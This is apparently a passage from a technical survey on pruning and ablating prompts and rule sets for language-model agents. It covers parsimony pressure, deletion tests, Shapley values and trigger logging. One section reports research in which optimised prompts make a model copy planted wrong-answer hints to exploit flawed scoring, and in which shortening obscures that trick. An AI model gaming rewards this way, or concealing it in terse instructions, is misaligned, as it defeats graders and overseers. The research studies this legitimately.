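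Another approach is to penalize length only when it does harm. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) applies this to searches for formulas that fit data. Its method checks whether the candidates' scores on the training examples correlate with their scores on separate ones. When the correlation breaks down, it uses the covariant penalty to shorten the formulas, and otherwise it lets them grow. This reduced overfitting on two real data sets. The same test would suit evolved rule sets, where many surplus clauses survive because they happened to raise the score on the training examples.

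Theorists have studied how the tie-break affects a search on problems simple enough for proofs. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses a search that keeps one program and changes it a little at a time. On two standard test problems, a preference for smaller programs makes the search prune useless parts whenever there are many of them, after which it improves the score easily. Without the preference, the programs grow, but only moderately. The paper also suggests making deletions more frequent than insertions, which would favour short programs without changing the score. A search that uses a language model could similarly ask for a deletion in every second revision.

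The tie-break can also block progress completely. Suppose the warehouse robots would gain from two clauses, "When handing over a load, call out its weight" and "If you hear a weight above 20 kg, fetch a trolley." Neither clause helps without the other. A search with no length preference can add the first by chance, keep it because the score hasn't fallen, and find the second later, but a search that breaks ties in favour of the shorter set rejects the first clause every time.

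Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, proved that this can make a search hopelessly slow. Their programs are collections of symbols, with right and wrong copies of each variable, and they compared three ways of awarding points:

| A variable earns its point when | Tie-break for the shorter program | No preference about length |
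|---|---|---|
| Right copies outnumber wrong ones by a set margin, such as two | Fails | Succeeds in experiments |
| At least two thirds of its copies are right | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly |
| At least two thirds are right, with a bonus for larger majorities | Succeeds | Fails |

"Fails" here means that the time needed grows faster than any power of the problem's size. In the first problem, a variable with no copies needs two correct copies before the score improves, and the tie-break removes the first before the second can be added. In the third, the bonus rewards adding copies, and a search that doesn't prune fails because its solutions grow too large. So neither pruning nor leaving solutions unpruned is safe for every problem.

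Kötzing and colleagues solved all three problems by joining two whole programs end to end and then pruning the result. Each program had solved a different random share of the variables, so joining them added complete working groups of copies, which pruning did not remove. A language model that writes both trolley clauses in one revision avoids the obstacle in the same way, by adding them together. A system like Thareja and colleagues', which adds one rule at a time and keeps it only if the score rises, would never find the pair, even though it has no penalty on length.

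### A penalty applied to noisy scores

In Kumar and colleagues' search, a clause with no effect had about an even chance of being accepted, and running more simulations didn't help. A length penalty lowers that chance, and more simulations then lower it further. If the penalty is 0.02 per clause, a useless clause is treated like an unpenalized clause that lowers the score by 0.02. With the noise they measured under the human-written rules, the search would accept a useless clause 34% of the time with two runs per candidate and 19% with ten.

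The same penalty applies to useful clauses. With two runs each, it lowers the chance that a clause passes from 84% to 73% if the clause adds 0.05, and from 66% to 50% if it adds 0.02. The penalty therefore removes some slightly useful clauses along with useless ones, and the search would need more runs to tell them apart.

### Shortening a prompt after the search

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) shortened prompts after the search that produced them, without changing the search itself. They used the prompt optimiser GEPA to write instructions for a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one group of tasks, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a planted hint to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded that answer. The model that revised the prompts was told that, all else being equal, "shorter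 instructions are better", but the prompts still contained a lot of unnecessary text.

The shortening procedure has four steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro divides the finished prompt into segments that could be removed, such as sentences, list items and phrases.
2. It proposes five combinations of segments to delete, after seeing every earlier attempt and its reward.
3. Gemini writes the five shortened prompts, adjusting the wording around the deletions so that the text still reads properly, and the program scores each on 100 tasks.
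4. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the prompts on the front of length against reward and scores them again on separate tasks.

In all three groups of tasks, some prompts shrank to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of their reward. Biddulph and Carroll print eight examples, each the shortest version that kept at least 90% of the reward. These range from 28% to 54% of the original length. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, seven lost between 0.03 and 0.08. The eighth, a prompt for a word puzzle, was cut from 1,787 characters to 663 and gained 0.02.

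Biddulph and Carroll also tried running GEPA with a length penalty, but found that deletion worked better. The model that proposes deletions has a record of the ones it has already tried, and the procedure returns a range of prompts instead of a single compromise between length and reward. Deletion also can't add text, so any unnecessary text that remains was in the original prompt.

A segment can survive even if the prompt doesn't need it. A prompt with 20 segments has more than a million possible combinations, and the procedure tries at most 100. The shortened word-puzzle prompt, for example, still has a line of phrases containing "the", left over from a list that also covered "in", "of", "to" and "a". Perhaps that line matters and the other four don't, but no experiment tested it separately. The rewards are also noisy. On 100 multiple-choice questions, a reward of 0.9 has a standard error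 of 0.03, so the procedure can easily misjudge a segment that adds 0.02. The second round of scoring tests a shortened prompt only as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the prompt needs every segment.

### What shortness is worth

Shortening a text doesn't seem to help the models that act on it if the information stays the same. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) asked a weak model to recover five settings that it could learn only from a written description. The model recovered all five from a 38-word description and from a 664-word one containing the same facts. When the description contained only one or three of the facts, the model recovered one or three settings, respectively. They repeated the test with 28 settings, many with confusingly similar names, and again found no harm from length itself.

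Omitting details did cause harm in another experiment, in which one model described a program file and a second model rebuilt the file from the description alone. Across 11 files, rebuilt programs passed more of the original tests when the description was longer relative to the code, with a correlation of 0.88. All four files that failed every test had descriptions less than 45% as long as the code. Most of those files were also large, and in large files a single bad import can stop every test from running, so brevity was probably not the only cause. But some of the failures came directly from omitted details, such as the exact wording of an output or a requirement that an object never change after it is created.

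Shortening a rule set therefore mainly helps the auditor. Cutting it from 20 clauses to ten reduces the number of pairs of clauses to check from 190 to 45. If the deleted clauses had no effect, removing them also keeps the auditor from believing in precautions that don't exist. Biddulph and Carroll argue that shortening makes a prompt easier to interpret because readers can be more confident that the remaining instructions matter. They measured length, reward and whether a judging model could still find the trick in the text, but did not test whether people understood the shorter prompts better.

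Shortening a prompt can make it harder for a reader to predict what the model will do. Five of the six printed multiple-choice prompts lost the instruction to solve the question normally when there was no hint. Half of the questions had no hint, and the shortened prompts could have earned their rewards of 0.79 to 0.87 only if the model still answered most of those questions correctly. The instruction was redundant because Qwen answers questions correctly without being asked to. A reader has to know this about Qwen to predict half of its behaviour from the shortened prompt, and another model given the same prompt might look for hints everywhere.

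### Dense wording and missing reasons

How a search measures length affects what it produces. If it counts clauses, it rewards candidates that pack three conditions into one long sentence. If it counts characters, it rewards abbreviations and dropped words. In either case, the rule set can become harder to read as it gets shorter. A procedure that can only delete is less prone to this problem, but it still has to join the remaining sentences, which can change their meaning.

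For example, one prompt that Biddulph and Carroll shortened originally had instructions to look for text claiming to give the correct answer, use the letter given there, and write the final answer as "Answer:" followed by a letter. The shortened version keeps the search but drops the instruction to use the letter. Its wording is that if the text exists, "your final answer MUST be formatted exactly as" the format given. Taken literally, that sentence is only about formatting, yet the shortened prompt earned a reward of 0.85. To score that much, the model must have copied the planted wrong answer on at least 70% of the questions with a hint, even if it answered all the others correctly.

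The purpose was explicit before the deletion. A careful reader might still guess it from the shortened prompt, which uses the same placeholder for the letter in the planted text and in the answer. Biddulph and Carroll report that every multiple-choice prompt that kept at least 34% of its length still stated the trick. This one kept 46%, so their judging model presumably inferred the purpose in the same way.

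Penalties also tend to remove the reasons attached to rules, since deleting a reason often doesn't change what agents do. In the warehouse, "Announce your destination before moving, so that others can plan around you" would become "Announce your destination before moving." A reader will probably still assume that the announcement helps other robots plan, when it helps only because it uses up a turn. The rule is short and reduces jams, so no penalty of reasonable size will remove it or reveal why it works.

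### The safeguard that no test triggered

Every form of parsimony pressure uses two numbers, score and length. Neither an inert clause nor a dormant one changes the score in the tests, and if the two are equally long, they receive the same penalty. No penalty setting can then remove one and reliably keep the other.

Suppose Kumar and colleagues' constitution had included the rule "If another agent steals from you, do not steal back." Nobody attacked or stole under the evolved rules, so the rule would never have applied. A tie-break on length, a fixed length penalty and a Pareto front of length against score would all favour the same constitution without it. Now suppose the agents share the grid with outsiders who do steal after the search is over. Without the rule, one theft could start a feud, and ten attacks or thefts would lower the group's score by 0.2, the maximum deduction for conflict.

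A length penalty may still remove the rule even when the tests include outsiders. If a thief appears in one run out of ten and the rule prevents such a feud each time, the rule is worth 0.02 per run on average, twice as much as a length penalty of 0.01. But if the search tests the shorter constitution in only two runs, there is an 81% chance that neither includes a thief (0.9² = 0.81), and the results will then usually show no benefit from the rule to offset the penalty. With ten runs the chance is still 35%. The penalty is therefore most likely to remove rules against rare events, including events that would do severe damage.

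A search can better protect the rule against retaliation by placing a thief in a fixed share of its runs, so that every candidate faces one. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of, and each added danger requires more runs. Designers can also exclude chosen clauses from the length count or lock them against editing, as He did with the line about answer format. The locked rule will survive any penalty, but its survival isn't evidence that agents would obey it unless some test includes a theft.

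## Deleting clauses to find out what each one does

A length penalty deletes clauses to shorten a rule set, but a tester can also delete a clause to measure its effect. The tester removes clause c from a finished rule set R, runs the agents again and calculates F(R) − F(R − c), the average score with the clause minus the average score without it.

Deletion tests can contradict a careful reading. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with reprogrammable wiring to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The search could use 100 of the chip's cells. Once the evolved circuit worked, Thompson traced its wiring and crossed out every cell with no path to the output, since according to the diagram those cells could not affect it. He then looked for the largest set of cells whose outputs he could hold constant at the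 same time without changing the circuit's behaviour. This set contained about two thirds of the cells. A few of the remaining cells had no path to the output, but holding them constant made the circuit worse. Thompson concluded that they affected the rest by some physical route missing from the diagram, such as the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Prompts have the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues' grid-world rules include an instruction to broadcast that, according to the rules' priorities, never applies, but the model still processes that sentence on every turn. Deleting it would show whether it affects the model's behavior anyway.

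### Rules that cover for each other

Suppose the warehouse robots have three rules. Under Wait, a robot waits outside an aisle until the aisle is empty. Under Keep Out, a robot may not enter an aisle with another robot in it. Under Unload, a robot unloads as soon as it reaches the shelf. Either aisle rule is enough to prevent collisions, but the robots jam if both are removed.

| Rules present | Orders delivered |
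|---|---|
| Wait, Keep Out and Unload | 12 |
| Keep Out and Unload | 12 |
| Wait and Unload | 12 |
| Wait and Keep Out | 8 |
| Wait alone, or Keep Out alone | 8 |
| Unload alone | 2 |
| None | 2 |

Deleting Wait or Keep Out alone has no effect, and deleting Unload alone reduces deliveries by four orders. The single effects add up to four, but deleting all three rules reduces deliveries by ten. An engineer who removed every clause with a measured effect of zero would remove both aisle rules and cut deliveries from 12 to 2. Measuring again after each removal prevents this mistake, because once Wait is gone, deleting Keep Out reduces deliveries by ten.

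Pairwise deletion finds the problem directly. The interaction between clauses a and b is the cost of deleting both, minus the two single effects:

I(a, b) = [F(R) − F(R − a − b)] − [F(R) − F(R − a)] − [F(R) − F(R − b)].

The interaction is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10 for Wait and Keep Out, and 4 − 0 − 4 = 0 for Wait and Unload. It is negative for clauses that work only together. If calling out a load's weight and fetching a trolley for heavy loads add three orders only when used together, deleting either or both loses three orders, so the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. Deleting them one at a time therefore counts the same three orders twice.

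*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of redundant instructions in a real instruction file that an optimiser had written for a spreadsheet agent. Removing either instruction barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it. Kumar and colleagues' rules 5 and 6 could be another such pair, because both discourage broadcasting.

Seven rules have 21 pairs, few enough to test, but longer files have far more. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 1,776 instruction files for coding agents and found that the number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 221.5% over its history, while the average length of an instruction rose by only 5%. One file in ten ended with 131 instructions or more. A file with 131 instructions has 8,515 pairs, and testing them all would still miss cases where three instructions each do the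 same job.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group, takes every combination into account. Start with no rules, add them one at a time, and note how much the score rises with each. Then average over every possible order. With three rules there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Wait | Keep Out | Unload |
|---|---|---|---|
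| Wait, Keep Out, Unload | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait, Unload, Keep Out | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep Out, Wait, Unload | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Keep Out, Unload, Wait | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Unload, Wait, Keep Out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unload, Keep Out, Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

The three averages add up to the ten orders that the rules are worth together. The two aisle rules get equal credit, and neither looks useless any more. But 3.67 doesn't predict the result of any particular edit. Deleting Wait from the full set loses no orders, while deleting it after Keep Out has been removed loses ten. A clause that helps alongside some clauses and does harm alongside others can also average out near zero. An engineer deleting one clause needs to know its effect in the current rule set. A Shapley value is more useful as a warning that when a deletion has no effect, the reason may be redundancy.

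The number of orders grows quickly with the number of rules, but many orders pass through the same combinations, so an exact calculation needs only one score for each subset of the rules. Seven rules have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact Shapley values for short instruction files. Deleting one step at a time left many steps tied, as did testing each step alone, but Shapley values separated them. One reason for the ties was coarse scoring. A benchmark with a handful of pass-or-fail tasks gives many versions of a file the same score, so a step affects the score only in combinations near the point where a task starts to fail.

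For longer files, both groups estimate the values from a sample. Li and colleagues calculate that ten random orders of a 50-part file, with 40 tasks per version and two ways of removing text, would take 40,800 agent runs. They cut this to roughly 1,900 by using eight tasks per order and stopping once a partial file scores about as well as the whole.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the values of a file's parts add up to its measured benefit. On four benchmarks, the sums of their Shapley estimates were between 95% and 104% of the benefit. The sums of the single deletions were far off. One was +0.875 when the true benefit was +0.198, and two were −0.5 or lower. The close match for the Shapley estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because within any one order, the steps from the bare file to the full one must add up to the total, whatever the individual values are. The single-deletion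 sums were also very noisy, and on two of the four benchmarks their confidence intervals include the true benefit. A better test used files in which Li and colleagues had planted a redundant pair, a complementary pair, a harmful part and a useless one. Their method recovered all four roles, while single deletion gave the redundant pair a value of zero and counted the complementary pair twice.

### How many runs a deletion takes

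Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ under both versions of a rule set. The difference between two averages of n runs then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect an effect δ four times in five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² runs of each version.

An effect of 0.02 takes 100 runs of each version if σ is 0.05, the spread under Kumar and colleagues' human-written rules. Under the evolved rules they reported a spread of 0.008, for which the formula gives 2.56, or three runs. Kumar and colleagues put the cost of a search with about 180 simulations at $50 to $100, or roughly 28 to 56 cents per simulation. At that price, they could have tested their seven rules for these amounts:

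| What to run | Versions | Three runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set and each single deletion | 8 | $7–13 | $220–440 |
| The same, plus every pair | 29 | $24–48 | $810–1,600 |
| Every subset, for exact Shapley values | 128 | $107–213 | $3,600–7,100 |

Deleting each rule once would have cost less than the search that produced them, as long as the spread stayed small.

A tester may need more than three runs. With so few, the tester also has to estimate the spread from the same data, which raises the number to about four. Seven tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, and guarding against that raises the multiplier from 16 to about 25. The spread of 0.008 may also be too low. According to the paper, the ten runs behind it include the two from the search, which averaged 0.577, but the highest score reported for the ten is 0.570. If those two runs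 belong, the spread is at least 0.011. The published settings also fix the random seed, so all ten runs may have used the same map.

The largest uncertainty is whether scores would stay as consistent after a deletion, since consistency may depend on the deleted rule. If the shortened set had a spread of 0.05 and the full one kept 0.008, detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 51 runs of each. An effect of 0.1 would still show up in two or three, so a few runs per rule are enough to find any clause that the score depends on heavily. The main expense is the extra runs needed to distinguish small contributions from zero.

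The full rule set also needs to be rerun. A search picks the rule set with the highest score, and that score is partly luck, so comparing it with new scores for the shortened versions would make every clause look useful.

### What else a deletion changes

Removing a clause also shortens the prompt, which can itself change a language model's output. In He's experiments, changes in blank space alone moved accuracy by up to four percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore test each part of a file twice, once by deleting it and once by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. The filler version estimates how much the content helps performance, and the difference between the two versions estimates how much the extra length hurts it. A part can have useful content and still be too long, in which case rewriting it makes more sense than deleting it. Both estimates assume that the filler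 is neutral.

A deletion can also break the text around it. If one rule defines a red aisle as one with two robots in it and another tells robots to avoid red aisles, deleting the definition leaves an instruction that nobody can follow. The drop in score then measures the resulting confusion as well as the loss of the definition. Li and colleagues test only versions in which everything the remaining parts refer to is still present.

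Even a clean deletion shows only that a clause matters. Finding out why requires testing a rewritten version of the clause, as with the warehouse robots' rule about announcing destinations.

### Recording which clauses were triggered

Finding that a clause's deletion has no effect means little if the situation the clause covers never arose. A record of when each clause was triggered shows whether it did. This is easy to keep for a symbolic list, because the program can log the number of the rule it carries out at every step. If the ramp rule has no entries, the lift never broke during the tests, and deleting the rule would have shown nothing about what it does.

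For rules in plain language, a tester can write a small program that checks each rule's condition against the recorded state of the simulation. It could count how often an agent stood on a tile with two needed resources, or how often any agent attacked. These counts are more reliable than the agents' own account. The agents in Kumar and colleagues' printed samples name the rule they are applying, but a model can name a rule and still act as it would have without that rule. A sentence can also affect a model's behavior when its condition is false, so a trigger count of zero doesn't prove that the sentence had no influence.

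Engineers who verify computer hardware met a similar problem in the 1990s. They use a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach and reports whether a required property always holds. The property "every request is eventually granted" holds in a design where no request can ever be made, so the checker reports a pass. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa called this a vacuous pass. They reported in 1997 and later work that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the design's surroundings.

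The check is a kind of deletion in which the tool replaces "granted" with something impossible and runs again. If "every request is eventually followed by the impossible" still passes, there are no requests, and the part about granting had no bearing on the result. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a much richer language of properties. They defined a part of a property as irrelevant if no replacement for it would change the result, and showed that for a part that occurs once, it is enough to try "true" or "false" instead of every possible replacement. Their method can also produce an example of the design satisfying the property in an interesting way, such as by granting a request that somebody makes. An auditor of evolved rules could similarly ask for one recorded run in which the clause changed what an agent did.

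A model checker can prove that a clause has no effect because it checks every reachable state. When a clause has no effect in test runs of language-model agents, it may still have one in situations the runs didn't cover.

Aviation has a related requirement for individual conditions. Under the standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical aircraft software have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay fixed. The name for this is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a robot should call for a relay if it is carrying a load and either its battery is low or the shelf is far away. Four tests are enough, where trying every combination would take eight:

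| Carrying a load | Battery low | Shelf far | Call for a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the load, the first and third only in the battery, and the last two only in the distance. Each of these changes flips the outcome. In the rule "if battery is below 20% or below 10%, go to the charger", no pair of tests can show the second condition changing the outcome, because a battery below 10% is also below 20%. The developers would have to justify the condition or remove it.

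The same idea would suit rules for language-model agents. A tester could show an agent two observations that differ only in the condition in one clause, repeat each a few dozen times, and compare the actions. Each trial takes one model response, while a grid-world run takes up to 180. The test can also create rare situations, such as an attack that never occurred in the simulation. It measures only the effect on a single decision, so a clause can change an agent's action without improving the group's result.

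### Cortex, a tool that adds and deletes by measurement

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) builds deletion tests and trigger records into a working tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers steer the agent with a general project file, rules, and skills, and Cortex tests the rules and skills. A rule enters the prompt automatically when the agent reads a file the rule covers. A skill appears only as a one-line description until the agent decides to open it.

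Cortex saves tasks from a developer's own sessions, together with a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. When the developer keeps making the same correction, a model writes one new rule or skill to prevent the mistake. The agent then attempts the tasks with and without the new text. A cheap first round covers the tasks that prompted the correction, with two attempts per version, and a second round covers every task with three. Cortex keeps the text only if all of these hold:

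- it wins at least two more attempts than it loses;
- no task loses more than one attempt out of three;
- no task that always passed before loses any;
- the text was triggered, which means that a rule loaded or the agent opened a skill.

If only the second or third condition fails, Cortex repeats the affected tasks before it decides. To prune, Cortex runs the comparison in reverse, removing one existing item at a time. If the item was never triggered, Cortex labels it "unmeasured" and keeps it. Giampieri's reason is that a skill needed only twice a year looks useless the rest of the time. He cites a study of robots in which testers deleted clauses because tasks still passed without them, although those tasks had never tested safety conditions such as consent.

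Giampieri tested Cortex on a small invented code project with four conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke, such as reading the time only through the project's own clock module. In four independent runs, Cortex kept 18 of the 26 items it tested. The agent's pass rate rose from 21.5% to 76.5% on new tasks about the conventions. On ordinary bugs, where there was nothing to learn, the pass rate stayed almost the same.

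He then gave Cortex 29 items whose correct verdict he knew in advance:

| Kind of item | Number | Triggered | Kept | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo skills | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Harmful rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful skills | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Useful rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful skill, tied to certain files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful skills, always listed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

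The placebos were plausible advice irrelevant to the project. Cortex kept no placebo and nothing harmful, but Giampieri acknowledges that this proves little. The agent never opened the placebos or the harmful skills, so they could have no effect. The harmful rules did load, but most tasks in the first round failed anyway, and damage shows only on a task that would otherwise pass. One harmful rule did make such a task fail, but Cortex still reached no verdict because no task in that round could show an improvement.

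Ten of the unopened items showed a gain in the first round, nine of them by a single attempt on a single task. Without the trigger records, those gains would have counted as evidence that the items helped.

Pruning went less well. Cortex correctly kept four useful items; removing any one of them lost at least nine attempts. Giampieri had planted four more, and Cortex gave the expected verdict on two, deleting one placebo and skipping a skill that no task could reach. It kept the other placebo because two tasks did worse without it, although the agent never opened it in the 18 attempts where it was available. The program checks for losses before it checks the trigger record, so it recorded this placebo as worth keeping instead of as unmeasured. The loss was probably chance, though the placebo's description was in the prompt throughout and could have had some influence. Cortex's plan left out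 the last item, a skill that the agent never opens, so the skill stayed in place without the "unmeasured" label that Giampieri's test required.

The project's version history also still contained the deleted text. When Giampieri repeated the pruning with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, the agent read the text of project items in 72 of the 300 attempts made after a removal. Attempts in which the agent had read a removed item did no better than the rest, so the leak probably didn't change the verdicts here, but in another test it could easily make a vital rule look unnecessary.

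The items' effects also changed with Sonnet 5. The set of four that had raised Haiku's pass rate by 66.7 points raised Sonnet's by 5.6, and Cortex marked two of the four as removable. The deletions therefore need to be repeated for a new model, and new tasks can also make this necessary. In one of the four runs, Cortex had narrowed its rules about money to five named files. The rules loaded in Cortex's test tasks and passed, but they loaded in none of the 30 attempts at new tasks about money.

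### Reading a clause instead of deleting it

Testing items cost between $33 and $129 in each of Giampieri's four runs, so a model that could predict the verdicts from the text would save a lot of money. After the runs, Giampieri tried this with an outside model called Jev. Jev estimated how many of the tasks that would load each candidate were really about that candidate's subject.

These estimates did not predict the measured verdicts. One item that Cortex kept had an estimate of only 17%, while one that it rejected for making a task worse had an estimate of 75%. Only two items were rejected for that reason, so this comparison is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from the 35% threshold, below which Cortex prints a warning. Skipping every candidate below it would have avoided three pointless tests but lost six of the 18 items worth keeping. For three of four skills, Jev also overestimated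 how often the agent would open them, by up to 54 percentage points.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by having GPT-5.5 read an instruction file and score each part. They then removed parts, starting with the lowest-ranked, and tracked performance. The model's ranking beat a random one, so reading gave it some information about each part's value. But its ranking did worse than one based on single deletion, the crudest measurement, and the ranking based on their Shapley estimates did best.

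### Deleting all the rules at once

Most papers that delete learned rules do it in one block. Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, describe a system that learns separate interaction rules for different teams of language-model agents. The rules tell agents what to hand over to one another and when to stop. To find out whether they help, Cao and colleagues removed all of them and kept the teams:

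| Benchmark | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 77.00 | 67.00 |
| LOCA-Bench (office and shop software) | 67.08 | 58.33 |
| BeyondSWE (updating software dependencies) | 40.51 | 36.71 |
| LoCoBench (restructuring code) | 65.65 | 66.40 |

The rules as a whole clearly help on the first two benchmarks. On the last one, the agents did slightly better without them, though the 0.75-point difference on 80 tasks could well be noise. Cao and colleagues attribute the gains to retained experience of how agents work together. Removing the whole block can't show whether one rule about handovers produced all ten points on GAIA, or whether several useful rules outweighed some harmful ones. Removing it also shortens every agent's prompt, and Cao and colleagues did not test a version with irrelevant text of the same length.

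Deleting everything is still a sensible first experiment, because it takes only one extra version and shows how much there is to explain. A tester can then delete half of the rules at a time. If one rule in 64 accounts for all ten points, six rounds of halving will find it. If removing either half alone doesn't lower the score but removing both lowers it by ten points, each half contains a rule that can compensate for the loss of one in the other, and the tester can look for a pair.

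## Text that works for reasons other than what it says

A deletion test can't show whether a clause works through its meaning, because a language model also responds to the length, tone and vocabulary of its prompt. Rewriting the clause can separate these causes.

### Four ways to rewrite a clause

Suppose the warehouse robots have only one rule about aisles, "Wait outside an aisle until it is empty", and deleting it causes collisions. A tester can try four changes:

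| Test | What the robots receive | Expected result if the meaning does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Do not enter an aisle before everyone has left it" | Collisions stay rare |
| Negation | "Go straight into an aisle even if it is occupied" | At least as many collisions as with no rule |
| Replacement | "Workers painted the aisles green earlier this year" | As many collisions as with no rule |
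| Transfer | The original rule, given to a different model | Collisions stay rare |

Testing one paraphrase is rarely enough. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on introspection in language models, with the prompt written first as a plain instruction and then as a conversation. The Llama models reproduced the earlier result with both versions, the Qwen-2.5 models with neither, and Qwen-3-32B only with the instruction. A tester who had tried only one wording on Qwen-3-32B would have attributed to the model a result that depended on the prompt.

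If a rule and its opposite both reduce collisions, the robots are probably reacting to the mention of crowded aisles and not to the instruction. Some text does have the opposite effect when negated. *Concept Tokens* (2026) added to a model an artificial word learned from definitions of a concept such as hallucination, the invention of facts. Asserting the word made the model hallucinate more, and negating it made the model hallucinate less. Negation can also reveal effects that deletion misses. If robots wait outside aisles by default, deleting the rule changes nothing, but reversing it may cause collisions, which would show that the model responds to instructions on the subject.

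The replacement should be as long as the original, as Li and colleagues' filler was, but the tester also has to decide how irrelevant to make it. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their internal activations, compares an explanatory document with several others of about the same length. Meaningless filler controls for length, a cheerful text about gardening controls for tone, and a history of introspection in human psychology controls for topic.

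A tester could also replace only part of a clause, for example by keeping the instructions in Kumar and colleagues' rule Deposit First and swapping its stated reason for an irrelevant one. If agents deposited just as promptly, the original reason would have no effect on their depositing and would serve only the reader.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The second model may be unable to follow the rule, or it may already behave that way without it. The second explanation could be why the items that helped Claude Haiku so much in Giampieri's tests of Cortex did little for the stronger Sonnet 5.

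The rule about announcing destinations could pass all four tests even though its stated reason is false. Robots would announce their destinations under any clear wording of the rule, and the jams would return if the rule forbade announcements or if it were replaced with a sentence about paint. The tests all change the text, so they can show that its meaning produces the behaviour, but not why the behaviour helps.

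### Misleading prompts that worked as well as good ones

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran a large replacement test on the models of that time. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to present the sentences, in five categories:

| Category | Example of the added text |
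|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters, and most of the tests gave them four to 256 solved examples. Nearly all the models did much worse with no added text, which suggests that they were using the instruction. Replacing the instruction points to a different conclusion, because with examples to learn from, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates, such as a remark about fish stock, as with instructive ones.

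Some models performed better with the moderately misleading templates and others with the extremely misleading ones. This counts against the models having ignored the added text altogether, because then the type of misleading template would have made no difference.

The choice of answer words had a larger effect than the instruction. When Webson and Pavlick swapped the words, so that "no" meant the second sentence followed, the median accuracy of one small model with 32 examples was 22.2 percentage points lower. A misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" often did far better than a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog". A reader of such a prompt would probably have expected the instruction to matter more.

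Agents that follow an evolved rule set usually get no solved examples, so the closest comparison is with the tests that had none. Most models scored only slightly above chance in those tests, except the T0 family, which had been trained on many tasks with written instructions. T0++, which had the most such training, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category. Even so, it scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with an irrelevant remark about Middle English. It had apparently recognised the usual task from the layout of two sentences and a yes-or-no answer.

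### Arithmetic as a Star Trek log

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had three open models improve their own prompts for school mathematics problems. In the best-known result, Llama2-70B's system message (the general instruction before each problem) was an order to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly", and the model's answers began with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They concluded that an affinity for Star Trek apparently improves the model's mathematics.

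Battle and Gollapudi's tables give little support for this. With the Star Trek prompt, the model solved 66% of the 50 problems used to tune that prompt, compared with 44% with the best message the researchers had assembled by hand. On 50 other problems, it solved 52% with the Star Trek prompt and 68% with the hand-assembled message. But the researchers had picked the hand-assembled message for its score on those other problems, so each prompt did better on the problems used to tune or select it. With no system message, the model solved 60% of the second set.

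Other prompts from the same experiment were just as odd. These are the results on problems that played no part in tuning them:

| Model and number of problems | Content of the optimised message | Solved with no message | Solved with the optimised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 100 | Output "even" or "odd", depending on the sum of two numbers | 35% | 39% |
| Llama2-13B, 100 | Solve 2x + 3 = 7 | 47% | 46% |
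| Llama2-70B, 50 | Star Trek | 60% | 52% |
| Llama2-70B, 100 | The life of a president's adviser depends on the answer | 63% | 60% |

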